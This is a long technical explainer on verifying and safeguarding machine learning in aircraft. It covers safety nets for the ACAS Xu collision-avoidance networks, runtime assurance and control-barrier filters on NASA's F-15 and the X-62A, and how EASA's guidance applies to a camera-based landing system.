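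Together, the network and the list are certain to match the original table at every grid point, however poor the network is, because a worse network only makes the list longer. This also restores some of the traceability that learned software usually lacks, since the table gives the right answer for each grid point and engineers can check every one.

Christensen and colleagues built safety nets for HorizontalCAS and its vertical counterpart, VerticalCAS:

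| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Time per answer on a desktop processor | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

The system needs only one answer a second, so even avionics a thousand times slower than the desktop would be fast enough.

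The memory saving is less convincing. Christensen and colleagues compare their results with a table of at least 4 GiB, but that figure is for ACAS X, and HorizontalCAS has only about 2.15 million grid points. The safety net returns only the best advisory. A plain list with one byte per grid point would do the same in about 2.1 MiB, less than half the safety net's size, and would need no network. For VerticalCAS, the list would take about 35 MiB, compared with 223 MiB for the safety net. The researchers estimate that tighter storage could shrink that safety net to about 20 MiB, but packing two advisories into each byte would shrink the list to 17 MiB.

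A network could still be worthwhile at full scale, where a plain list would be enormous. The researchers estimate that the full range of ACAS Xu conditions would need about 1.2 billion grid points per network. At HorizontalCAS's error rate of 0.35 percent, 40 such networks would make about 170 million mistakes, and even at 13 bytes each, the corrections would fill 2.2 gigabytes. One current flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory, so the networks would have to be considerably more accurate for the corrections to fit.

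The guarantee also doesn't cover how well the grid represents real encounters. HorizontalCAS's grid has bearings 9 degrees apart, so for an intruder 40,000 feet away, rounding can shift the calculated position sideways by more than 3,000 feet. Earlier work on safety nets, which Christensen and colleagues summarise, did prove agreement over continuous regions, but only for aircraft at the same altitude with fixed speeds. A safety net also reproduces any advice in the table that leads to a collision.

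The method suits problems that already have a complete table of right answers, small enough to check point by point. It would not help with turbulence forecasting, because nobody has a table of the right forecast for every state of the atmosphere.

### What a proof leaves out

The strong-right property covers about six billionths of its network's input range. Checking ten properties, or even a hundred, leaves most inputs unexamined. A closed-loop property such as "no near-collision" covers far more, but a program that turned away from every aircraft within ten miles might satisfy it and still be useless. TCAS already gives so many unnecessary alerts in busy airspace that reducing them was a main reason for developing ACAS X. A proof also applies only where its assumptions hold, so one that assumes crews follow every advisory doesn't cover an encounter like the one over Überlingen.

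Sensor error is easier to include if its size has a known limit. If the measured distance may be wrong by up to 200 feet, the proof has to hold for every distance within 200 feet of the measurement, and Julian and Kochenderfer's method can prove this. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) instead calculates probabilities of safety, whose accuracy depends on its model of how aircraft move. Neither approach helps when a sensor fails to detect the intruder, as SQ321's radar apparently failed to detect the storm.

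Storing only the best advisory for each position can also lead to a bad choice when measurements are uncertain. Suppose each advisory has a score, where lower is better. There is a 60 percent chance that the intruder is in a position where descending scores 10 and climbing scores 30, and a 40 percent chance that it is in one where descending scores 500 and climbing scores 10. On average, descending scores 206 and climbing scores 22, so the aircraft should climb. A program that stores only the best advisory for each position would use the one for the likelier position and descend. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen trained their networks to reproduce the scores partly for this reason.

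Properties are harder to define for camera images, because nobody can write down which combinations of pixel values show a runway, whereas "the intruder is 250 to 400 feet away" is a pair of inequalities. Checking every input is also infeasible, since there are about 10³⁰ possible black-and-white images of just ten by ten pixels. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends Reluplex to convolutional networks, which are often used for images, but a better solver doesn't supply the missing definition. Engineers can prove narrower properties, such as that slightly brightening one particular photograph won't change the network's answer.

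*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes a camera-based landing system that checks during the approach whether the runway corners the network reports fit the runway's known shape. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) presents a method that also does part of the proof during operation, verifying only the states a vehicle could reach in the next few moments and triggering a backup if the check fails.

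## Learned flight controllers on the X-62A and safety filters in flight

A network that flies a fighter jet is harder to check before flight than a collision-avoidance network, because it commands a continuous range of movements and must handle far more situations. Teams that have flown learned controllers have therefore relied mainly on a pilot or a conventional program to override the network in time.

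### Adapting to damage on NASA's F-15

In 1984, the US Air Force lost a B-1A bomber after its wings changed sweep without a matching transfer of fuel, which left the aircraft less stable than its control system could handle. Bosworth cites the loss in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* as an example of a sudden change that an aircraft with an adaptive controller might survive.

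NASA tested the idea on a heavily modified F-15. The conventional part of the controller calculated how the aircraft should respond to the pilot's stick, moved the control surfaces to match and corrected any error. A neural network added a further correction, adjusting its weights up to 80 times a second until the remaining error was small. It needed no information about what had broken. The network counts as learning AI under the FAA's definition because its weights changed in flight, but it was little more than a weighted sum, with seven inputs for pitch.

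The team simulated damage by changing how the canards, small surfaces ahead of the wing, responded to the angle of attack. A more negative setting made the aircraft less stable. Bosworth measured the phase margin, which is how much further the aircraft's response could lag before the control loop became unstable. The lag is expressed as an angle within one cycle of oscillation.

| Canard setting | Phase margin without adaptation | Phase margin with adaptation |
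|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 47° | 47° |
| −1.0 | 41° | 47° |
| −1.25 | 28° | 41° |
| −1.5 | 17° | 46° |
| −1.75 | 12° | Not yet flown |

At −1.5, adaptation almost tripled the margin. The gain in tolerable delay was smaller, because the adapted loop also reacted about twice as fast. Bosworth's figures imply that the loop could tolerate an extra delay of 0.21 seconds with adaptation, compared with 0.15 seconds without it.

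However, the weights kept changing when the pilot repeated a manoeuvre that moved the stick back and forth at rising frequency, and one weight reached its limit. The changes made the controller react more strongly, which Bosworth warns could eventually have excited vibrations in the airframe.

A jammed tail surface caused more trouble. The F-15's two stabilators, the moving halves of its tailplane, control both pitch and roll, so if one jams, the aircraft rolls whenever the pilot tries to pitch. In *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, Burken, Hanson and colleagues report pilots' ratings of close formation flying with this failure, on a scale where lower is better. The average was 4 without the network and 5 with it, and one pilot's rating went from 4 to 7. There were too few ratings to be definitive, but the flight data also showed the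 pilot and the aircraft overcorrecting for each other.

Burken and colleagues traced this to one of the network's inputs, the output of the conventional error correction. That signal rose and fell with the same error the network was learning from, so the weight on it grew quickly even when errors were small. A delay of 50 to 60 milliseconds between the network and the flight computer also created new errors whenever the pilot moved the stick. The growing weight made the aircraft overreact, and the resulting oscillation made the weight grow even faster. A redesigned network dropped that input and learned more slowly during violent manoeuvres. The average rating improved to 3, and in one test the largest roll-rate error was 7 degrees per second, half the figure without a network.

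### Learned agents on the X-62A

The X-62A VISTA (Variable In-flight Simulator Test Aircraft) is a modified F-16 at the US Air Force Test Pilot School in California. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used it in its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme to fly software agents that choose their own manoeuvres.

The agents started in simulation. In an earlier DARPA contest, eight finalists' programs fought one another and human fighter pilots in simulated dogfights. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes an entry that used reinforcement learning to train several policies, each for a different part of a dogfight, and switched between them as the fight developed. In December 2022, developers loaded their software into the X-62A and flew it over several days, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation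 to Live Flight* (2023).

DefenseScoop (2024) reports that the agents controlled the aircraft's flight path, but they probably did not set the angle of each control surface. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a simulation of the same aircraft in which a network trained by reinforcement learning commanded throttle, roll rate and load factor (the number of g the aircraft pulls). On the real X-62A, conventional software can turn roll-rate and load-factor commands into movements of the control surfaces.

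Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second apart. Safety pilots on board could disengage the agent at any time, but never had to during the dogfights.

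Kohler calls this the first use of machine-learning-based autonomy in flight-critical systems. A neural network on NASA's F-15 had added corrections to flight commands years earlier, so the claim holds only if "autonomy" means flying the aircraft rather than just helping a pilot.

Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that officials declined to say how often the agents won, and said the purpose was to show that they could test such agents safely. The flights support that claim, but they provide little evidence about the agents' reliability, because even 21 flights without an intervention would be compatible with the safety pilot having to step in on 13 percent of flights. That calculation also assumes that the software stayed the same, but the team sometimes uploaded new versions in mid-air.

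In May 2024, the X-62A VISTA, an AI-controlled F-16, carried Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall at more than 550 miles per hour while pursuing a crewed jet (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*). *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that VISTA did not use real-world sensors or face uncooperative opponents.

Tests in April 2026 began to fill the first gap. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that agents used data from an infrared sensor pod to intercept airborne targets 27 times in eight flights. In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an agent was flying a standard F-16 fitted with an autonomy kit. The kit leaves the jet's core software unchanged, and the pilot can switch between human and AI control. DARPA plans to use these aircraft to test several agents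 at once, including in combat beyond visual range.

All of these flights were trials. James Valpiani, then commandant of the Test Pilot School, said there was no route to certifying an aircraft controlled by machine learning (Breaking Defense, 2024). The experiments could go ahead because the aircraft had protection separate from the learned controller. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) credits the X-62A's "safety trip" system with letting teams change an agent and fly it again within hours.

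### Taking over while recovery is still possible

Runtime assurance makes this kind of protection part of the design. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) credits to a 2001 paper by Sha. Engineers first proposed it for testing new controllers and updating old ones during operation, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety in Deep-Learning-Powered Autonomous Systems* (2025). It has three parts and a rule that connects them:

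| Part | Job | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Complex controller | Flies the aircraft as well as possible | Good performance, but no proof of safety |
| Backup controller | Brings the aircraft to a safe condition | Strong evidence that it works from every state in which it may have to take over |
| Monitor | Checks the aircraft's state against a boundary | Strong evidence that it detects danger in time |
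| Switching rule | Specifies when the backup takes over and when it hands back | Proof that recovery is possible at every switch |

The backup only has to keep the aircraft safe, not do the complex controller's job, such as winning a dogfight. Automatic ground collision avoidance, a conventional system on the F-16, monitors the terrain and the aircraft's path. If it predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up, which can protect a pilot who has lost consciousness in a hard turn.

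The boundary has to lie well inside the actual limit. Suppose the backup needs one second to level the wings and can then reduce the rate of descent by 20 metres per second every second. An aircraft descending at 100 metres per second loses 100 metres while it rolls and 250 metres while it pulls out, so the backup must start at least 350 metres above the lowest safe altitude. At 50 metres per second, the aircraft needs only about 113 metres. A monitor that always switched at 200 metres would act too late at the higher speed and earlier than necessary at the lower one. The switching rule therefore has to depend on whether the backup could still recover if it took over now.

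NASA ran into this problem on the F-15. Its neural network ran on a single computer with no duplicate, so the engineers mainly feared a hardover, a fault that drives a control surface rapidly to one side and holds it there. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues) describes a monitor that disconnected the network when the aircraft exceeded preset limits. When the team inserted a hardover in pitch, the monitor tripped at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. A hardover in roll caused unacceptable sideways acceleration that never reached the limit, so the monitor didn't trip.

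The team replaced this monitor, which reacted only after the aircraft moved, with a floating limiter that acted on the network's command by putting a moving window around it. Within the window, the command could change as fast as the control surfaces could move, but the window moved slowly, so a command that kept pushing in one direction soon reached the edge. The limiter then held the command there, paused the network's learning and, after a tenth to a quarter of a second, returned the aircraft to conventional control. In the same pitch test, the response peaked at about 2.3 g.

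Runtime assurance reduces the evidence needed about the learned controller but requires more about the monitor and backup. If the controller did something dangerous once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor and backup failed to catch it once in a million times, the combined rate would be one in a billion hours, the figure aviation expects for catastrophic failures. Testing could establish the controller's rate, but the failure rate of the monitor and backup is much harder to establish. Multiplying the two rates is also valid only if the failures are independent, and a faulty airspeed sensor could easily cause errors in both the network and the monitor.

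ASTM F3269 is a standard practice for using runtime assurance to bound the behaviour of complex aircraft functions. It gives developers a recognised structure for their safety argument, but they still have to show that their own monitor and backup work.

### Control barrier functions

A Simplex switch is abrupt because the complex controller keeps full command until the switch removes it entirely. A control barrier function allows a gentler filter, which starts to adjust commands as the aircraft nears a limit.

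Engineers define safety as a function h of the aircraft's state, such as its height above a minimum altitude. The aircraft is safe as long as h is zero or more. The filter takes the command that the pilot or agent requests and makes the smallest change that satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −α × h

where dh/dt is the rate of change of h and α is a positive constant. The rule lets the aircraft approach the limit, but more and more slowly. If it always approaches at the fastest permitted rate, h shrinks as h(0) × e^(−αt), which gets ever closer to zero without reaching it. Any slower approach leaves h larger.

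Suppose the software can command vertical speed directly, and α is 0.1 per second. An aircraft 300 metres above the floor may descend at up to 30 metres per second, and one 100 metres above it at up to 10. If an agent requests a steady descent of 20 metres per second from 300 metres, the filter does nothing for the first five seconds. At 200 metres, the requested speed reaches the limit and the filter begins to reduce it. Ten seconds later the aircraft is 74 metres above the floor, and twenty seconds after that it is 10 metres above it. If the agent commands a climb, the filter leaves the command unchanged.

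With a larger α, the filter interferes less, but the aircraft may have to manoeuvre harder. With α at 0.5, the rule would permit a descent of 150 metres per second at 300 metres. To keep following the rule, the aircraft would then have to slow its descent by 75 metres per second every second, an upward acceleration of more than 7 g on top of normal gravity. The simplified example omits this problem because it assumes that vertical speed can change instantly. On a real aircraft, h must account for what the controls can do.

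One solution is to calculate h by simulating the backup manoeuvre. The computer predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the manoeuvre started now, and sets h to the smallest safety margin along that path. It also checks that the manoeuvre would end in a safe condition. As long as h stays at or above zero, the aircraft can still reach safety by flying the backup manoeuvre.

### Barrier functions on a fighter jet

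In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) report flying a filter of this kind on the X-62A in September 2024. They believe this was the first use of control barrier functions on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. A human pilot flew all 14 test points over five flights and tried to break the limits. The backup maneuver was a level 180-degree turn, which turns the aircraft away from a boundary without changing its altitude.

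Their system, Guardrails, doesn't calculate the smallest possible change to the command. That would require working out how the predicted margin responds to small changes in each part of the aircraft's state, which takes too much computation for a detailed aircraft model. It blends two commands instead:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

The weight λ is e^(−βh), where β is a constant, so it is close to 0 far from a limit and reaches 1 at the limit. If h were a distance and β were 0.01 per metre, the backup would contribute 5 percent of the command at 300 metres, 37 percent at 100 metres and 90 percent at 10 metres. Because λ depends on the aircraft's state, not the pilot's request, a pilot who turns away from the limit still shares control with the backup until the margin grows. A smallest-change filter would let that command through immediately.

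| Limits | What the pilot did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Load between 0.2 and 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick | Commands stayed within the limits, but the measured load exceeded them by fractions of a g |
| Altitude between 18,700 and 22,700 feet | Pushed against the ceiling, then the floor | The aircraft stayed within the limits, with mild bouncing near them |
| Geofence (a boundary on the map) | Flew straight at it, then tried to roll into it | Guardrails turned the aircraft parallel to the fence and kept it there |
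| Geofence and altitude floor | Approached both in a shallow descent | Guardrails banked the aircraft to about 60 degrees and raised its nose, and the pilot later took over |
| Geofence, floor and load | Attacked the limits repeatedly, in one test for ten minutes | The aircraft stayed clear of the fence and the floor, with slight load overshoots |

Singletary and colleagues count every test point as a success. The record supports this for altitude and the geofence, but the aircraft slightly exceeded its stated load limit. The team had simply capped the load command, because their model predicted that the aircraft would approach the commanded value without overshooting. The real controls behaved in a more complicated way. A small extra margin would probably have prevented the overshoots.

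The aircraft bounced because the system blended the pilot's commands with the backup controller's. As the pilot pushed towards the floor, the backup gained influence and lifted the aircraft. This increased the margin and returned influence to the pilot, who pushed down again. A stronger backup would reduce the bouncing but also the pilot's control, which the team chose to preserve. Guardrails also activated earlier than necessary near the floor.

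A pilot trying to exceed the limits is a reasonable substitute for a badly behaved agent, but a faulty program can reverse its commands many times a second, faster than any pilot could. The 2024 simulation did apply a barrier-function filter to a learned controller, with another aircraft approaching head-on. Bennet (2026) reports in *U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School Completes Two Accelerated X-62 VISTA Test ...* that one of the April 2026 programmes put a third-party agent on the X-62A and tested, in flight, safety protocols meant to keep autonomous systems within limits set by operators. Bennet gives no figures for how well the protocols worked.

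### What defeats a filter

A filter protects the aircraft only as well as its measurements allow. If the altimeter reads 50 metres too high, the filter in the simplified example will let the aircraft sink towards a level 50 metres below the floor while still calculating a positive margin. Engineers can raise the floor by the largest expected error, but as with collision-avoidance proofs, that doesn't help if a sensor misses a hazard altogether.

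Limits can also conflict. In one X-62A test, Guardrails banked the jet to 75 degrees to stay clear of the geofence. Holding altitude at that angle takes 1/cos 75°, or 3.9 g, which left only 0.1 g below the 4 g limit to stop a descent. At 200 metres per second, a level turn at 75 degrees has a radius of about 1.1 kilometres. Lowering the limit to 2 g would restrict the bank to 60 degrees and increase the radius to 2.4 kilometres, so an aircraft flying straight at the fence would have to start turning more than twice as far away.

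Guardrails handles several limits by using the smallest of their margins. In theory, an aircraft that starts inside the safe region always has a command that keeps it there. If a gust or a fault pushes it outside, no command may satisfy every limit, so engineers need to decide beforehand which limit to relax. For example, the filter should usually let the aircraft exceed 4 g briefly to avoid hitting the ground.

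The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the model. Guardrails treats the jet as a single point in still air and does not model changes in airspeed. A quarter turn at 60 degrees of bank and 200 metres per second takes about 18 seconds, and in that time a 20-metre-per-second wind blowing towards the fence would carry the aircraft about 370 metres. The aircraft also lost speed rapidly on some of the test flights, and at low speed it may not be able to produce the lift that the backup turn requires. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack.

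Some researchers train a neural network to serve as the barrier function, which adds another way for the filter to be wrong. Henzinger and colleagues propose checking the function during operation over the states just ahead, which can give a warning before the vehicle leaves the region where the function is valid. They tested the method on a simulated satellite rendezvous.

Needless interventions can make a safety filter less effective over time, because a pilot who has learned to expect false alarms may override a necessary intervention. If a dangerous command occurs once in 1,000 flight hours and the filter intervenes unnecessarily once in 10, about 99 percent of its interventions will be needless. NASA's floating limiter had a related problem in simulation. During the most severe failures, it sometimes disconnected the network within a few hundredths of a second, when the aircraft most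 needed the network's help.

Relaxing the limits reduces these interventions but also the margin for error. Another option is to give the complex controller information from the backup, so that the controller approaches the boundary less often. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes an earlier design, Neural Simplex, that does this for control. It proposes extending the cooperation to perception, where a learned system and a simpler safety system both interpret sensor data. Cooperation makes the two parts less separate, so engineers have to show that a mistake in the learned part can't spread to the part meant to catch it.

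## European rules for machine learning in aircraft, applied to a vision-based landing system

A camera in an aircraft's nose can help a pilot line up with the runway, even at an airfield without an instrument landing system (ILS), which guides airliners down with radio beams. The Swiss company Daedalean built and flight-tested a prototype called the Visual Landing System for small private aircraft. EASA uses it as a worked example in *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024), better known as Concept Paper Issue 2.

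A neural network finds the runway in the camera image and works out its outline. Conventional software calculates the aircraft's position from the outline, smooths the result over time, and shows the pilot how far the aircraft is from the correct approach path. Daedalean intended the system for paved runways in daylight and good visibility.

### Levels of authority

EASA classifies a system by what it does and how much authority its user keeps. Issue 2 defines six levels, from 1A to 3B. *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026), a September summary for other regulators, also lists a Level 0. The last column of the table below applies each definition to landing.

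| Level | What the system does | User's authority | Landing example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to decisions | Not applicable | Sorts recorded approach images |
| 1A | Helps the user gather or analyse information | Full | Shows the pilot the runway and the approach path |
| 1B | Helps the user decide | Full | Suggests landing or going around |
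| 2A | Acts automatically, under the user's direction | Full: the user can check every decision and stop every action | Steers the approach while the pilot monitors it |
| 2B | Makes some decisions and acts on them, under supervision | Partial: the user can still stop every action | Shares the landing with the pilot as a virtual co-pilot |
| 3A | Decides and acts, with a safeguard | Limited: the user can override it after an alert, where safety requires | Lands while a remote operator oversees several aircraft |
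| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | None | Lands with nobody able to intervene |

Daedalean's system is Level 1A because it only displays information. It would be at least Level 2A if an autopilot followed its guidance, even if the pilot had already decided to land, because EASA counts automatic execution of a pilot's decision as Level 2A. A system keeps the highest level it can reach throughout the flight, and when in doubt, the developer must assume the higher level.

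Level 2A covers authority over both control, such as following the approach path, and mission decisions. EASA's example of a 2A function is choosing whether to land or go around at decision height, the lowest point at which a crew may still be undecided. This is a mission decision because going around abandons the goal of the approach. The pilot can overrule the system in both cases but may have little time to do so. An airliner at 140 knots on a 3-degree path descends about 740 feet per minute, so from 200 feet it reaches the ground in about 16 seconds. EASA acknowledges in its September summary that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

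EASA considers the consequences of failure separately from the level. It judges that even as a display, the landing system could contribute to a hazardous failure, and that coupling it to an autopilot could make the consequences worse. For now, the agency will accept learned components only at assurance levels C and D, or only at level D if they learn from unlabelled data. On an airliner, software that can contribute to a hazardous failure normally needs level B, so the landing system would probably be excluded. Rules for small aircraft generally require less rigour for the same severity, so Daedalean's intended use is more likely to qualify there.

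### Defining the conditions and collecting images

Learning assurance is planned evidence that a model's data, training and testing support its intended use. EASA adds it to conventional software assurance, which still covers the camera, the display and the ordinary code.

The developer first describes the conditions in which the whole system will operate. For the landing system, these include altitude, distance from the runway, approach angle, sideways deviation, time of day and weather. The developer then derives an operational design domain for the learned part, which adds properties of the image such as brightness and contrast. The range for one parameter can depend on the value of another. On a 3-degree path, an aircraft three nautical miles from the runway should be about 950 feet above it, so the network doesn't need images taken from 5,000 feet at that distance.

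The description has to be specific enough to account for conditions such as glare and snow. A low sun can blind the camera even in good weather, so the domain needs a limit on brightness or on the sun's position. A paved runway under fresh snow on a clear morning also meets the condition "paved, daylight, good visibility", so the developer must either collect images of snowy runways or explicitly exclude them.

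The next requirements concern the data, including its source, accuracy, labelling and coverage. For this system, several people independently mark and check the four corners of the runway in every image, and inspectors review a statistical sample. Daedalean also used the same source of images in development as in operation, because a network trained on one camera's colours and distortions may perform worse with another's.

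To check coverage, EASA suggests dividing the domain into boxes and counting the images in each. With six flight conditions and two image properties, each split into five ranges, there are 5⁸ = 390,625 boxes. Ten thousand images would leave at least 97 percent of them empty. Many boxes describe impossible combinations, but someone has to identify them. The count also misses anything outside these eight variables, such as a river beside the airfield that looks like a runway. EASA acknowledges that nobody can list every possible background.

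The developer then divides the images into three sets, using the training set to adjust the network's parameters, the validation set to help choose between versions, and the test set for the final check. Daedalean had a separate group build the test set and left its images unlabelled until the test phase. It also made sure that the validation and test sets included runways that were not in the training set.

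This matters because images of the same runway resemble each other. Suppose a network makes no serious errors on 1,000 test images from 50 unfamiliar runways. If the images were independent, the tester could claim with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/1,000), or 0.3 percent. But if the network tends to succeed or fail on a whole runway at once, the effective sample size is only 50, and the same formula gives a bound of 5.8 percent.

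EASA prefers real test images but accepts simulated ones where real ones are hard to get. Simulated images of snow can help fill a gap, but a system's success on them is good evidence of how it will perform in real snow only if the simulation reproduces how snow hides edges and reflects sunlight.

### Training, verification and use in flight

During training, the developer must document the network's design, the training method, the starting values and the computers used. For the landing system, engineers repeat the training on different subsets of the images to see whether the result depends heavily on a few of them. If leaving out the images of a single airport made the network much worse, they would know that its performance depended on too little data. The final network must be frozen, because Issue 2 does not cover systems that keep learning in service.

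Verification starts with the generalisation gap, the difference between the network's error on its training data and its expected error on new data. The developer estimates a limit for this gap and checks it on the test set. EASA also requires tests in adverse conditions, which for a landing camera should include a low sun, faded markings and a dirty lens. Engineers can also identify which parts of an image most affect the network's output. If a hangar beside the runway mattered more than the runway's edges, the network might fail at any airport without a similar hangar.

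The requirements limit the landing system's errors over sequences of images as well as in single images. If the network failed on one image in a hundred at random, the conventional smoothing software could filter out most of the failures. But at 30 images a second, five seconds of glare can spoil 150 images in a row, and smoothing cannot recover the missing information.

The developer then moves the network to the aircraft's computer, often after rounding its weights or removing some to make it smaller. EASA requires evidence that this has not harmed the network's behaviour. In its example, EASA recommends doing most of the verification with the final network on the final hardware, so that less depends on the training computers. Daedalean's flight tests used uncertified commercial hardware, including graphics processors (GPUs), so they did not verify the network on its final hardware. EASA's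 *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* reports a separate analysis that identified several challenges in making GPUs comply with avionics hardware guidance.

In flight, the system monitors the camera and the image quality, and estimates whether each image resembles the training data. If an image doesn't, or if the network's uncertainty is high, the system withdraws its guidance. These checks easily detect a dead camera, but a water drop on the lens is harder to detect because most of the image still looks normal. The cockpit display therefore shows an enlarged view of the runway with the corners the network found, so the pilot can check whether the corners are in the right place.

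The system also records its inputs and outputs so that engineers can compare them with GPS and, where available, ILS. If storage is limited, it can save only the cases where the sources disagree or the network's uncertainty is high. These records help engineers find new problems, such as a gradual change in the camera or a type of runway missing from the training data.

EASA considers that the landing system could meet all the objectives without an additional layer of protection. That seems optimistic, because the system was a prototype that flew on uncertified hardware and its developers had not written a complete set of requirements.

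### How a network can state its own uncertainty

In August 2025, Valentin and colleagues published a network that locates runways and estimates its own errors, along with a check for when those estimates are wrong. They tested this research system on stored images.

The network receives a crop of 224 by 224 pixels containing the whole runway. For each corner, it produces a coarse grid of scores and converts them to probabilities that add up to 1. The corner's estimated horizontal position is the average of the grid positions, weighted by those probabilities:

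x = Σ P(i, j) × x(i, j)

The vertical position works the same way. If two grid points 32 pixels apart have probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, the estimate is 8 pixels from the first. The average can fall anywhere between the points, so a coarse grid can still give a precise answer.

The network also outputs a standard deviation, σ, for each coordinate, as an estimate of its typical error. Nobody can label an image with the correct σ, so the network has to learn it from its own errors. The usual penalty for this kind of training is

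error²/(2σ²) + ln σ

The first term is large when the network makes a big error but outputs a small σ, and the second grows with σ. For an error of 2 pixels, the penalty is 2.0 when σ = 1, about 1.2 when σ = 2 and 1.5 when σ = 4. The penalty is therefore lowest when σ matches the network's typical error.

These estimates are reliable only on images similar to the training data. On an unfamiliar image, the network can output a small σ for a prediction that is badly wrong. Valentin and colleagues therefore adapted a method that GPS receivers use to find a faulty satellite signal. Conventional software finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the four corners, giving more weight to corners with a small σ. It then calculates where the corners should appear from that position and orientation, and compares the result with where the network predicted them.

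Four corners provide eight coordinates, while position and orientation together have six unknowns. The two extra coordinates allow the system to detect inconsistent corner estimates. If the stated uncertainties are correct, the total squared mismatch, divided by σ², exceeds a threshold c with probability e^(−c/2). A threshold of 9.2 would reject 1 percent of good images. At 30 images a second, that is a false rejection about every three seconds, so a practical system would have to use a higher threshold or require several rejections in a row.

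In one example, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. No aircraft position could make a runway of the known length look like that, so the mismatch was large and the check flagged the result.

The weighted average was more accurate than a standard output layer with all three types of network tested:

| Type of network | Mean error, standard output (pixels) | Mean error, weighted average (pixels) |
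|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 1.46 | 0.80 |
| ResNet50 | 2.50 | 0.65 |
| EfficientNet B5 | 10.59 | 0.50 |

All the networks processed 30 to 60 images a second on a consumer laptop. The distance error caused by a half-pixel error depends on the view. If the near end of the runway looks 30 pixels wide from 3 kilometres away, a typical error of half a pixel at each of its two corners makes the width uncertain by 0.7 pixels, or 2.4 percent. A distance calculated from that width alone would then be uncertain by about 70 metres.

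The researchers tested the uncertainty estimates on ResNet18, the least accurate of the three networks when using the weighted average. The estimates were slightly smaller than the actual errors, and the researchers suggest increasing σ by about 20 percent for safety-critical use. Without that correction, a threshold meant to reject 1 percent of good images would reject about 4 percent, and one meant to reject one in a million would reject almost 70 in a million. The penalty printed in the paper gives the second term twice its usual weight, which would favour a σ that is too small. If the training code did the same, that may be one reason the estimates were too small.

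Making σ too large is not safe, because the check becomes less sensitive and lets more faulty results through. This follows from Valentin and colleagues' own analysis, although they call slight underconfidence preferable for safety.

The researchers tested the check by shifting the far end of the runway by 184 metres in the network's results. The altered cases were clearly separate from the normal ones. This is good evidence that the check can catch one kind of large error, but it doesn't show how small an error it can catch. They split the images at random, so the same runway could appear in both the training and validation data. The accuracy figures are therefore weak evidence of how the network would perform on unfamiliar runways, and they call for more tests on real-world images.

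The check can miss an error when all the corners are wrong together. At an airport with two identical parallel runways, a network that picked the wrong one would output four consistent corners. If a plough had cleared snow from only the middle of the runway and the network marked the edges of the cleared strip, the strip would be too narrow for its length. The check could catch that if the mismatch were large compared with σ. Glare over one corner should produce a large σ there, provided the training images included glare.

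### What is in force and what is still a draft

Issue 2 is dated 6 March 2024, according to Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*. It is guidance, not law, and EASA says it is neither definitive nor detailed. A developer who wants approval now has to agree the requirements with the agency for each project. They can do this through a special condition, which adds requirements for a feature that the normal specifications don't cover. EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems*, dated 19 April 2022, is one for machine learning. By the time of its 2023 roadmap, EASA was already using special conditions to apply its first two concept papers to certification projects.

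EASA published its first draft rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 in response to the European Union's AI Act, which took effect on 1 August 2024. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, the draft rules cover Levels 1 and 2 and systems that learn from labelled or unlabelled data. They would therefore cover the landing system as a display and, in principle, as a Level 2 guide for the autopilot.

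The comment period on the NPA closed in March 2026, and in September Ryan reported that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. The general framework also needs a second proposal to connect it to the rules for each area of aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* reported that EASA planned to issue that proposal in 2026, but it had not done so by September.

EASA published Proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. It adds coverage of Level 3, reinforcement learning, and symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules and facts. Because it is still a proposal, a system that lands an aircraft with nobody on board has only draft European guidance to follow.

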